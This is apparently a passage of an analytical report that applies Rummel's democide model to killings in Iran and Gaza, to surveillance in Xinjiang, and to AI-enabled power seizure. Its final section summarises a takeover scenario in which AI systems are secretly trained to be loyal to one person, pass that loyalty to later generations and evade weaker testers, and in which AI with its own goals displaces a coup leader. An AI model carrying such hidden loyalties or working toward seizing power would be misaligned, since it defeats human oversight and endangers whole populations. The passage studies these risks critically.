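Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of ten or more. UN Geneva reported an official toll of over 3,000, including members of the security forces, while civil society estimates ranged up to tens of thousands. By February, HRANA, a US-based human rights group, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths and was still checking thousands of other reports. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) gives an early estimate of more than 30,000 deaths in 48 hours, similar to a figure that two health ministry officials gave *Time* in January. The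 highest range, 35,000 to 40,000, appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres*.

The Iranian government made it difficult to count the dead. Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the shutdown severely hampered efforts to confirm killings, and its researchers turned to videos from hospitals and morgues. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran has never been allowed into the country. Its *Consolidated findings* of March 2026 reports that the mission sent the government 44 letters asking for information and received 12 replies, none with the underlying data. Hospital records will also be incomplete, because security forces beat and arrested wounded protesters in hospitals, which discouraged others from seeking treatment.

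HRANA's count is the best minimum because it rests on individual cases. The figures above 30,000 may be right, but they depend on accounts from officials and witnesses that nobody outside Iran has been able to check. In a country of 90 million, 7,000 deaths would be about one person in 13,000, and 30,000 would be one in 3,000. Even the lower figure is far more than the several hundred people the Iranian government killed when it crushed the protests of 2022.

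Most of what is known about the killings easily fits Rummel's definition of democide. In September 2026 the UN mission reported that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces" and that the dead included at least 221 children, some as young as two. The mission concluded that the government had committed crimes against humanity, including murder (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Wounded people who died because they were afraid to go to hospital might also count, under Rummel's rule on reckless disregard for life. But not every death in the official toll is democide. Rummel excluded armed civilians killed during a riot, and members of the security forces killed by protesters are not victims of their own government.

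The authorities went on to execute at least 29 men over the protests after summary trials, five of them in public, according to the mission. A rights group cited in *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) counted at least 121 people arrested over the protests who had been sentenced to death by November. HRANA's total for all executions was 2,003 in the year to October, up 29 percent, according to Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000 people in past year, rights group says* (2026). Many of those cases involved murder or drugs, so the figure is not a count of political killings.

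### What cameras and phones did in Iran

Iran had spent more than a decade building the means to watch its population. Around 2013, it began work on a national network that makes it easier to filter the internet and monitor users. People must register their phones and SIM cards, and security cameras across the country, including private ones, send the government a live feed. These details come from The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026), first published by *The New York Times*. Chinese-made cameras reached the country through local resellers, according to the Lowy Institute.

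The government also bought face recognition software. Abdelilah and Métézeau obtained leaked contracts for FindFace, a Russian program that entered Iran in 2019 through a chain of little-known companies. A licence from November 2020 cost about €80,000 and let the buyer search recorded video for up to 100 million faces. A second contract, from 2021, covered live identification from 200 cameras. An internal document from the Iranian supplier confirms that the software was used by the intelligence ministry and the Revolutionary Guards, which led the crackdown in January.

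How much these tools contributed to the killing is much less certain than that the government owned them.

| Period | Well documented | Alleged or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before the killing | Texts warned people that the authorities had noted their presence at protests | Phone location data identified the recipients |
| During the killing | The authorities cut the internet and mobile connections, and security forces fired on crowds | Face recognition was running |
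| After the killing | The authorities detained tens of thousands of people | Face recognition and phone data identified many of them |

The warning texts arrived in late December, when the protests were still small. Researchers later concluded that the government had most likely found the recipients through their phones' location data. The texts may have been meant to keep people at home, but the protests grew for another week and a half.

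The evidence that face recognition was used during the days of the shooting is one expert's assumption. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, told Abdelilah and Métézeau that the software was probably in use because the government needed everything it had, but the journalists note that nobody can verify this on the ground. The evidence for drones is better. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed*, drawing on CNN's reporting, describes a campaign that combined surveillance drones, communications blackouts and lethal force.

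Even if face recognition was running, the security forces had little use for it while they were firing machine guns into crowds. The blackout probably also deprived the government of some information, because people who are offline post nothing and send no messages to intercept. Gohdes found that killing in Syria was less targeted where the internet was down, and what is known of 8 and 9 January fits that pattern.

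Surveillance mattered more after the protesters had left the streets. As the government restored some internet services, it detained people it believed had attended the protests and questioned them for hours using face recognition and phone data, according to Iranians and a government security official cited in the *New York Times* article that The Irish Times reprinted. Some people who had posted about politics lost their mobile service or had trouble with their bank accounts. Mahdi Saremifar, a researcher with the digital rights group Holistic Resilience, said the government has a long list of names and can visit each person a month or two later.

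These accounts show that the police used the technology but not how many arrests depended on it. More than 24,000 people had reportedly been arrested by late January, but police can also find protesters through informers, hospital visits, seized phones and confessions under torture. Some Iranians also said the software had wrongly identified them, an error that can be fatal in a country where protesters risk execution.

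Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on more than 75 interviews, describes the repression that followed as Iran's fiercest in decades. Security forces dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed, and he next appeared blindfolded in a video of a forced confession. Intelligence officers threatened to arrest the mother of a student in Istanbul over her daughter's Instagram posts. Many Iranians told Reuters that fear now keeps people off the streets.

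In Iran, the government used information alongside mass killing rather than in place of it. It shot into crowds without knowing who was in them, and afterwards used its records to find survivors.

### Why one government detained and the other shot

Both governments were largely unconstrained. Iran holds elections for its president and parliament, but unelected clerics choose who may run, and the Revolutionary Guards answered directly to the supreme leader. China holds no competitive national elections. On Rummel's index, China would score at least as high as Iran, and probably higher, since the party controls more of society. If power alone determined the number of deaths, Xinjiang should have had more than Iran.

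| | Xinjiang since 2017 | Iran in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Almost none | Very little |
| Control capacity | Extremely high, with a vast number of officials | High, but unable to prevent a national uprising |
| Threat the rulers perceived | Terrorism and separatism in one region | The fall of the government |
| People detained | Hundreds of thousands to over a million | Tens of thousands |
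| Documented killing | Hundreds of deaths in custody | Thousands of people shot |

The clearest difference between the two cases is the threat each government faced. China had suffered attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, but Uyghur militants could not have overthrown the Communist Party, so the authorities had time to build camps and work through lists of suspects. Iran's rulers faced protests in every province, half a year after a twelve-day war with Israel that had exposed how deeply Israeli spies had penetrated the country. Officials called the unrest the "thirteenth day of war", as though the protesters were enemy soldiers.

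Each government's capacity for control may itself have affected the threat it faced. The Chinese authorities watched Xinjiang so closely that an uprising like Iran's could hardly have begun there. Clashes in Xinjiang were deadlier before the platform existed. In July 2014, according to the official account, police in Yarkand county shot 59 people they called terrorists. Uyghur exiles claimed that about 2,000 people had died. China says there have been no terrorist attacks in the region since the end of 2016. If that is true, surveillance and mass detention may have prevented some shootings by making resistance impossible.

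That is the best case for the substitution argument in Xinjiang, but the evidence can't settle it. The government controls all news of violence in the region. It also added street-corner police stations, camps and officials who stayed in people's homes at the same time, so nobody can say how much the platform contributed. As part of these measures, the government imprisoned perhaps one adult in ten.

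### Surveillance as a predictor of killing

Comparing Iran's crackdowns with one another is better than comparing Iran with China, because more conditions stayed the same. In November 2019, Iranian security forces killed at least 300 protesters by Amnesty International's count, and about 1,500 according to officials who spoke to Reuters. In 2022 they killed hundreds, and Amnesty found that this crackdown also involved crimes against humanity. Amnesty said the 2026 crackdown had the "same hallmarks" on a wider scale (AFP, *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests*, 2026).

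Surveillance grew throughout this period. The government created a central digital identity for citizens in about 2019 and bought FindFace between 2019 and 2021. The Stimson Center describes an app called Nazer that by 2024 let citizens report unveiled women in cars. The death toll, however, may well have fallen between 2019 and 2022, and then rose at least tenfold. It followed how threatened the rulers felt much more closely than the extent of surveillance.

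The technology is also spreading to countries with very different records of violence. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, finds that democratic and authoritarian governments alike use face recognition, spyware, phone extraction and social media monitoring to control dissent. Its case studies of face recognition include Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom, and its case studies of spyware include Poland, Greece, Egypt and Sudan. The maker of FindFace says it has 400 major customers in 34 countries, and almost any government could afford a licence at €80,000.

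These cases can't show how common such systems are, but they do show that an assessor can learn little from surveillance technology alone about whether a government will murder people, or how many. The cases include Britain, and also Sudan, where the army and the militia it is fighting have killed civilians on a huge scale, mostly by shooting, starvation and drone strikes.

Surveillance is a better predictor of what happens to the people a government does not kill at once. In Xinjiang it let the authorities sort a population of 13 million and detain those they distrusted. In Iran it helped the police arrest protesters weeks after they had gone home. Both governments now have records that would help them or their successors find the same people again. The Dutch and Rwandan registers became deadly only after the people in charge changed their aims, and Xinjiang's records are far more detailed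 than either.

An assessor judging the risk of killing should look at what the rulers fear and what they have done before. By early January 2026, Iran's government had shot protesters in two recent crackdowns without punishing those responsible, was losing control of the streets, and regarded the crowds as agents of a foreign enemy. All of this was known before 8 January, without any measure of the government's surveillance capacity.

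The internet shutdown was the last warning, but a shutdown on its own is an unreliable one. Iran also cut the internet during its war with Israel in June 2025 and again when American and Israeli airstrikes began on 28 February 2026, and neither shutdown accompanied a mass shooting of protesters. A shutdown is more alarming when large crowds are in the streets and the security forces have orders to show no restraint. On 8 January the killing began within hours of the shutdown, so the warning would have helped mainly people who could still get off the streets.

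## Gaza: wartime killing that regime type does not predict

Rummel found that a regime's power over its own people did not predict how many foreigners it killed. Israel's war in Gaza is a current example. Israel holds competitive elections, yet by October 2026 Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 74,000 Palestinian deaths in the war.

Israelis can remove their government, and in late 2026 they seemed to be doing so. Exit polls reported in *'Netanyahu has lost'* (Ben Kimon, Gordon and Azulay, 2026) showed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc falling from 68 seats to 50. On 6 December, his rival Gadi Eisenkot told the president that he had formed a government, though parliament still had to approve it (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates*, 2026).

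The people of Gaza could not vote out either of the two governments that had power over them. They had no vote in that election, and Hamas, which seized Gaza in 2007, has held no parliamentary election since. Before the war, Israel controlled Gaza's airspace, coast and most of its crossings, and collected data on nearly everyone who lived there.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people, mostly civilians, and took 251 hostages. Hamas governed Gaza in practice, so Rummel's definition of democide applies to it. The gunmen shot unarmed people in their homes and at a music festival, which fits his clause on directly targeting noncombatants. The deaths of soldiers who were fighting that day would not count as democide.

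### How the military reportedly chose its targets

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from people who used it. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described three systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggested buildings to attack. Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A third, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home.

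Lavender worked from surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Engineers give the software data on a set of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The software finds traits the militants share, then looks for them in everyone else. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score.

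Many civilians also have those traits, especially when war forces them to move. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or were using a militant's old phone. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people Lavender had marked and found by hand that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use, according to the officers, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no link to Hamas. But the check covered only one score threshold. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, which would probably have raised the error rate. The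 army did not attack everyone on the list, though.

The same officer spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm from the voice that the target was a man. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people for a December 2024 investigation, describes more varied checks that took from three minutes to five hours. Two of its sources said the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues had sometimes attacked people without any confirmation.

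The officers also said that the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the first weeks, and more than 100 for a senior commander on several occasions. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted figure had been one civilian for a high-level militant.

Israel's military disputes most of this. The IDF (2024, last updated October 2026) says it is completely false that these systems select targets on their own.

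| | Unnamed Israeli officers and soldiers | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people on how likely they are to be militants | Cross-references existing intelligence on militants |
| Who checks | Sometimes one officer, for about 20 seconds | An analyst, then an authorized officer, then the commander who decides on the strike |
| Civilian deaths accepted | A fixed number for each rank, early in the war | A separate judgement for every strike |
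| Errors | About 10 percent, which the army knew and tolerated | The tools reduce errors |

Much of this disagreement disappears if the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing what people did under pressure. But one contradiction remains, because the military denied to *The Guardian* in 2024 that it used any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence branch, had described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The lecture is good evidence that such a tool existed before the war, but it is not evidence of how carefully officers checked the results afterwards. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tool.

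### What automation added to the killing

According to the officers, the army first decided, after 7 October, to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as someone it could bomb at home, whatever their rank. Previously it had done this only to a few dozen senior commanders, whom its staff could investigate individually. They could not do that for tens of thousands of people, so the army then turned to software. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day.

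Automation therefore made it practical to apply a permissive policy on a large scale. Officers, not the automated systems, decided how many civilian deaths the army would accept and chose unguided bombs for junior suspects because those bombs were cheaper.

This kind of killing fits badly into Kalyvas's division between selective and indiscriminate violence. If an army bombs a house to kill one suspect and ten relatives die with him, it has selected one of the eleven dead. Better information about the suspect does not protect the other ten. It can put them in more danger, since the officers said they attacked men at home mainly because the surveillance system could find them most easily there.

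Supporters of the technology argue that it saves lives. The military told The Washington Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm, and Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argued that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war. An army without such software might also have shelled whole districts, as Syria's did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate, but finds no sign that anyone corrected the model while it was in use. Without an army's records of who it meant to kill and who died, outsiders can't tell whether accuracy improved.

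The software's share of the total toll is also unknown. One source said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two. The health ministry counted some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, about a fifth of its toll by October 2026, so most of the dead were killed after the period the officers described in most detail.

Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, goes much further and calls AI an active participant in atrocity. He argues that when designers, engineers, officers and politicians each contribute to a strike, a state can blame the deaths on a computing error. That is a real danger, but describing software as a participant makes the excuse easier. If a commander approves every strike, as the military claims, then that commander is clearly responsible for it.

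### The dead and the famine

The ministry's toll stood at 74,498 on 22 October 2026, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll rises to 74,498 amid continued Israeli ceasefire breaches* (2026). The killing continued after a ceasefire in October 2025 ended the heaviest fighting. DeCamp's *Israel Has Killed Over 1,500 Palestinians in Gaza* (2026) cites a ministry count of 1,501 deaths in the year after the ceasefire. Less than three weeks earlier, the Associated Press' *Palestinian death toll in Gaza war rises above 74,000* (2026) gave a ministry count of 1,145, so the two figures probably don't cover the same deaths.

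The ministry is part of the Hamas-led government, but *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000* (Shurafa and Magdy, 2026) reports that United Nations agencies and independent experts regard its records as generally reliable. The Israeli military told The Washington Post in 2024 that the data was full of inconsistencies. Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims* reports that a senior Israeli officer told Israeli media in January 2026 that the figures were broadly accurate, though the army later said this did not reflect official data.

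The best independent check suggests that the ministry undercounted deaths. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) asked 2,000 households around the start of 2025 who had died, and scaled the answers up to the whole population. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths in the first 15 months and another 16,300 from disease, accidents and other causes, according to Reuters (2026). The ministry had reported about 49,000 deaths by then (RNZ 2026). A survey of this kind also misses families in which nobody survived to answer.

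If the ministry were still missing deaths at the same rate, the toll in October 2026 would be about 114,000. That estimate is unreliable because the ministry has kept adding earlier deaths as it confirms them.

These figures include fighters, so none of them is a democide toll. +972, Local Call and *The Guardian* reported in August 2025 that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead by that May, when the ministry's toll was about 53,000. The military disputed the figures. The database would also miss fighters Israel had not identified by name.

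Hunger also killed people. In August 2025 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the UN-backed system for grading food crises, found famine in Gaza City and the surrounding governorate. The IPC classifies a food crisis as a famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, malnutrition among children is very high, and at least two people per 10,000 die each day from hunger or its interaction with disease. Many deaths in Gaza went unrecorded, so the IPC's reviewers inferred the death rate from other evidence.

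Israel called the finding false and said it relied on Hamas's data and a lowered threshold for malnutrition. The IPC replied that it had long used the lower threshold when health workers measure children's arms instead of their weight. In December 2025, after the ceasefire had let more food in, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

### Which deaths would count as democide

In September 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on the Palestinian territories and Israel concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel's foreign ministry rejected the report as distorted and false. The dispute is largely about whether Israel intended to destroy Palestinians in Gaza as a group. Democide doesn't require that intent, so even if the commission was wrong, it would still be an open question whether the deaths were democide. Rummel's definition has to be applied to each kind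 of death separately.

Rummel's notes to the clause on direct targeting of noncombatants cover indiscriminate bombing meant to frighten a population into urging surrender. Human Rights Watch cites press reports that the Gospel's categories included "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacked to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. If a strike killed people, orders that gave this as its purpose would be strong evidence of democide. Evidence that the army emptied the building first, or that Hamas was using it, would count against democide.

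Police are a harder case. In July 2026 an Israeli strike on a police station in the Jabaliya refugee camp killed six officers. *Israel's latest strikes kill a dozen people in Gaza, including police officers* (Shurafa, Magdy and Metz, 2026) reports that the military called four of the officers Hamas militants but gave no evidence of what they had done. The UN human rights office has said that Israeli forces seem not to distinguish police from fighters. Each case depends on whether the officer also belonged to an armed wing or was taking part in the fighting. Software trained on a loose definition of "Hamas operative" can't determine that, however accurately it finds people who fit the definition.

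**Attacks on military targets.** Rummel excludes civilians killed in attacks on military targets, such as those in a bombed village above enemy bunkers. Hamas's tunnels run under hospitals and schools, as even +972's sources agreed, so many deaths in strikes on those tunnels would fall outside his count. The laws of war also allow an army to attack a member of an armed group at home, so the exclusion might cover family killed with him.

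Read literally, the exclusion sets no limit on civilian deaths. One source said the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, and the exclusion would cover all of them because of his military role. But the first Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Rummel followed, prohibits attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether a strike was excessive depends on the civilian deaths and military advantage the commander expected beforehand, so the death toll alone is not enough to judge it.

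An attack on a real military target can still be reckless if the attackers ignored a high risk to civilians. The officers said that they sometimes bombed a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked again. Sylvia (2025) lists the lack of assessments after strikes among the concerns about these systems. An army that never finds out whom it has killed can't learn how often it is wrong, and if this continues after repeated warnings, it starts to look like disregard for civilians.

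Investigators could settle much of this with a random sample of strike files, if the files included the suspect's score, the checks that analysts made, the number of civilians they expected and the names of the dead. Careful checks and many cancelled strikes would support the military's account. If analysts spent only a few seconds on most files and nobody reviewed them later, that would support the officers' account.

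**Blockade and starvation.** Deaths from food blockades and withheld aid can count as democide. Israel controls every crossing into Gaza but one. Two days after the Hamas attack, its defence minister announced a complete siege, with no food or fuel. Israel later let supplies in, but stopped all of them for about eleven weeks from 2 March 2025. It says that Hamas stole aid and that the UN failed to distribute food waiting at the border.

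To test these claims, investigators would compare the food that entered each month with what people needed and account for the shortfall. They would also need records showing why officials closed the crossings. Officials' knowledge of the risk is easier to establish than Mao's, because the IPC had published warnings for months before it found famine. The number of deaths is less clear. By the ceasefire, the health ministry had attributed more than 450 deaths to malnutrition, but hunger also kills by making diseases worse, and the household survey ended before the famine began.

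### Scoring constraint by population and by institution

The constraints on Israel's government depend on whom it is dealing with. A single score for the country would miss this difference, which matters most in this case.

| Population | Vote for Israel's parliament | Other constraints on Israel's government |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli citizens, including Palestinian citizens | Yes | Civilian courts, opposition parties, a critical press |
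| Palestinians in the West Bank | No | Military courts, petitions to Israel's Supreme Court |
| Palestinians in Gaza | No | Petitions through Israeli groups, foreign pressure |

Palestinian citizens of Israel have enough political weight that Eisenkot's proposed government relied on Arab parties. Gazans had only indirect access even to the courts. Israeli human rights groups asked the Supreme Court to order the government to let more aid into Gaza, and the court refused in March 2025. Israeli politicians are still fighting over the court. In November 2026 parliament gave preliminary approval to a bill that would repeal an overhaul of how Israel selects judges, The Jerusalem Post reported.

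An assessor should publish a separate constraint score for each population a government controls and judge the risk of killing by the lowest, especially where the government also has deep surveillance and heavy weapons. An average can hide the danger to one group. If a state has 10 million citizens, for whom constraint scores 9 out of 10, and controls another 5 million people, for whom it scores 1, the average is about 6.3, which describes neither group.

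Institutions need scores of their own, to show where Rummel's islands of power might be. Gaza suggests what to measure:

- how many independent sources a target needs, and who can reduce that number
- whether commanders can tell a software prediction from a human report
- how junior an officer can be and still add names
- what happens to staff who object

On these measures, Israeli intelligence had fewer safeguards after October 2023, if The Washington Post's and +972's sources are right. The number of sources needed fell from two to one. Senior commanders could not see which findings came from an algorithm. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. Unit 8200 had already removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. Describing Israeli military technology without permission is a crime, so an outside assessor would have known little of this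 at the time. For that reason, secrecy itself should lower an institution's score.

Rummel's islands explain only part of this, because they imply that an agency escaped democratic control. In a Tel Aviv University poll in the autumn of 2023, fewer than 2 percent of Jewish Israelis thought the military was using too much firepower in Gaza. The elected government and most of its voters wanted a hard campaign, so even perfect civilian oversight of Unit 8200 might have changed little. The people being bombed were not among those voters. An assessment therefore needs both scores, one for the agency and one for the people it can kill.

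Some constraint came from outside Israel. +972's sources said the army stopped mass-producing junior targets partly because of American pressure, and one said the army also wanted to save bombs in case of a war in Lebanon. For people who cannot vote in the country attacking them, an ally that supplies that country's weapons may be a stronger check than its courts or elections.

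## A government that no longer needs human enforcers

Every government in Rummel's data relied on people to carry out its orders, and those people could refuse, leak plans or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could end that reliance. In their scenario, a small group or even one person uses AI to seize and keep control of a state, possibly an established democracy. They warn that such concentrated power could lead to atrocities, but they focus on how someone could gain power, not on how many people that person would then kill.

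### How a few people could take over a state

The scenario requires AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can run robots in place of soldiers. In April 2025, no existing system was close to this. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no government has replaced its army or police with machines.

A takeover could begin when leaders replace their staff with AI that obeys them, even if nobody is plotting a coup at that stage. Forethought imagines a military that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. The head of state would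 not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

Even if legislators insisted on robots that put the law first, someone could still give the robots a hidden loyalty, most likely the head of a leading AI company. He could replace his engineers with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until the company's systems were designing weapons for the army. Testers might miss the loyalty because their own AI was weaker than the company's, or because they could not inspect the training data. In 2025 it would have been very hard to do this to a prominent system without colleagues noticing, so the plan becomes practical only when few people still work on AI development.

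Someone with exclusive access to the strongest AI could seize power even if the army never bought machines secretly designed to obey someone else. They could hack the army's robots, or have AI design and build drones in a factory with no workers to report it. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs keep rising and because an AI project's leaders may withhold its most dangerous abilities from the public and their own staff. If many groups had equally strong AI, they could stop one another from seizing power.

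Several institutions would have to fail for all of this to happen, but a country could skip some of the steps. For example, a president who openly orders the civil service to use AI that obeys him does not need to have loyalty to him secretly built into it.

Once in power, the ruler could replace even the people who had helped him with AI. That would remove one motive for mass killing, since in van der Maat's theory leaders kill partly to defeat rivals who command troops. It would also remove the people best placed to stop him if he had some other motive.

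### What refusal has achieved

Forethought says that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, but the historical record only partly supports this.

| Case | Who refused, leaked or defected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Petrograd, 1917 | Soldiers who had fired on crowds mutinied the next day | The tsar abdicated within a week |
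| Denmark, 1943 | A German diplomat leaked the plan to round up Jews | More than 7,000 escaped to Sweden, and the Germans deported fewer than 500 |
| Manila, 1986 | Marines would not drive their tanks through a crowd, and air force pilots changed sides | Marcos fled the country within days |
| Beijing, 1989 | General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters | Other commanders led them in, and the army killed at least hundreds of people |
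| Syria, 2013 | A military police photographer smuggled out pictures of thousands of dead prisoners | Assad stayed in power for another eleven years |

Refusal brought down governments in Petrograd and Manila because many soldiers changed sides at about the same time. Few other commanders joined Xu, so the army replaced him. In Iran in January 2026, enough men obeyed orders to shoot thousands of people within two days. People remember the cases in the table because somebody refused, so these cases can't show how often refusal works.

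A plan is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. Suppose that preparing a massacre takes 100 officials, and that each has a 2 percent chance of warning someone. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, that chance rises to about 90 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another.

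However, mass killing may never have needed wide cooperation. In *Final Solutions*, Valentino (2013) argues that the impetus usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, and that the killing often goes ahead without the wider society's active support. At the Nazi death camp at Treblinka, for example, about 30 SS men and roughly 100 auxiliary guards murdered at least 700,000 people in little more than a year.

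Governments have also found willing killers easily. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish town. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted. The battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

If refusal seldom stopped the killers, machines that never refuse would add less to the risk than Forethought's argument suggests. But the guards at Treblinka depended on railway workers, police and officials across Europe to find the victims and bring them there. In Denmark, where many people helped Jews hide and escape, most Jews survived. A government also needs far more people to withstand a national uprising than to kill prisoners it already holds. Refusal has probably done more to bring down governments than to stop massacres, so the main effect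 of automated enforcers may be to make a murderous government harder to remove.

Robots could refuse orders to fire on a peaceful crowd more reliably than frightened conscripts. Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and dividing control of military AI among several officials. But one change to the software could stop every robot from refusing, whereas conscripts each decide for themselves. The protection would therefore depend on who could change the software and whether anyone else had to approve the change.

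### Scoring the new government

Suppose a state scores 4 on Rummel's totalitarian scale and 3 on his democracy scale. It then introduces AI that monitors everyone's messages, payments and travel, which raises its totalitarian score to 7. Its weak elections and courts do not change. Later its leader stages a coup and abolishes the elections.

| Stage | Totalitarian scale | Democracy scale | TotalPower | TotalPower squared |
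|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI surveillance | 4 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| After AI surveillance | 7 | 3 | 13 | 169 |
| After the coup | 7 | 0 | 16 | 256 |

Surveillance raises the squared term by 69 points, or 69 percent, but the estimated death toll need not rise by the same percentage. Rummel's regression estimates the logarithm of the toll, so the added points multiply the estimated toll by an amount that depends on the coefficient, the weight the regression gives to each point. To illustrate with two invented coefficients, the toll would be about five times as high if each point added 0.01 to the logarithm, and about twice as high if each point added 0.005.

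Even the correct coefficient would not make this a forecast. Rummel describes the pattern behind TotalPower as the degree to which coercive power "penetrates and controls" institutions and "individual behavior". Mass surveillance therefore raises the score more or less by definition, and the estimated death toll rises with it even if the rulers have no new reason to kill. Rummel compared different regimes, many of which had gained deep control by destroying their rivals. He did not follow a single regime as it bought better equipment. East Germany's secret police grew for decades without any matching rise in killing.

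The index also leaves out the most important change in Forethought's scenario, the replacement of human enforcers with machines. Two dictatorships could both score 16 even if one relied on 200,000 police officers and the other on machines, and the regression would not distinguish between them. Rummel's data cannot show what difference the machines would make, because no regime in his sample had them.

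### Other problems with extrapolating from past regimes

Four governments account for about 128 million of the 169 million deaths in Rummel's count, or 76 percent. He attributed 61.9 million to the Soviet Union, 35.2 million to communist China, 20.9 million to Nazi Germany and 10.2 million to Nationalist China. His later additions for colonial rule and China's famine reduce the four governments' share to about 65 percent.

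Four cases are little evidence of how often such governments arise. They make up just under 1 percent of Rummel's 432 state regimes. If they were independent random events, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about one regime in 400 to one in 40. But the cases were not independent, because the Soviet Union helped both the Nationalists and the Communists in China, and the Communists took power by defeating the Nationalists. Someone forecasting the worst outcomes of AI-enabled control would therefore rely on a few linked events from the middle of the twentieth century.

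Because Rummel used logarithms, the four regimes do not dominate his regression. But he wrote in a note that all four had killed more people than the regression implied. Squaring and cubing his variables did not help, so he concluded that some condition was missing. The note can't be right about the Soviet Union, for which the regression gave a higher toll than his own estimate. If he was right about the others, the regression omits a cause of the largest tolls, and the government in Forethought's scenario would be near the top of his scale.

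Rummel's totals count killings over a regime's whole lifetime, so they are hard to apply to a government that might last indefinitely. In Rummel's account, less fanatical successors made older regimes less deadly. Forethought thinks a ruler could leave AI systems to pursue his goals after his death, in which case such successors might never take power. Even a low rate of killing would eventually produce a large toll. At the highest estimate for East Germany, one person in 170,000 a year, a state of 100 million people would kill nearly 600,000 in a thousand years.

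A company might also hold this power. In one of Forethought's examples, a company automates its workforce, earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has tiny drones "neutralise" key officials and declares himself acting head of state. From then on he would count as a government under Rummel's definition. If the drones killed the officials, those deaths would be harder to classify, because the killer was then a private company acting against the state. Rummel's regression also would not measure the company's power well, since he measured national power by population and most of this company's power would come from machines.

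AI systems that took power for themselves would fit Rummel's work even less well. Forethought warns that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on AI with goals of its own, which could later push him aside. If it then killed people, perhaps no official would have known about the killings or intended them. Nobody knows whether an AI would have anything like the fears, grudges and ideologies of human rulers, and we can't find out from data on those rulers.

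### Rulers who do not need people's work

In the past, rulers' need for labour killed some people and protected others. Rummel estimated that the Soviet labour camps killed almost 40 million people, nearly a quarter of his world total. His figure may be far too high, but forced labour was certainly deadly. A government with cheap robots would have little economic reason to run such camps, and less reason to terrorise people into working or handing over their crops.

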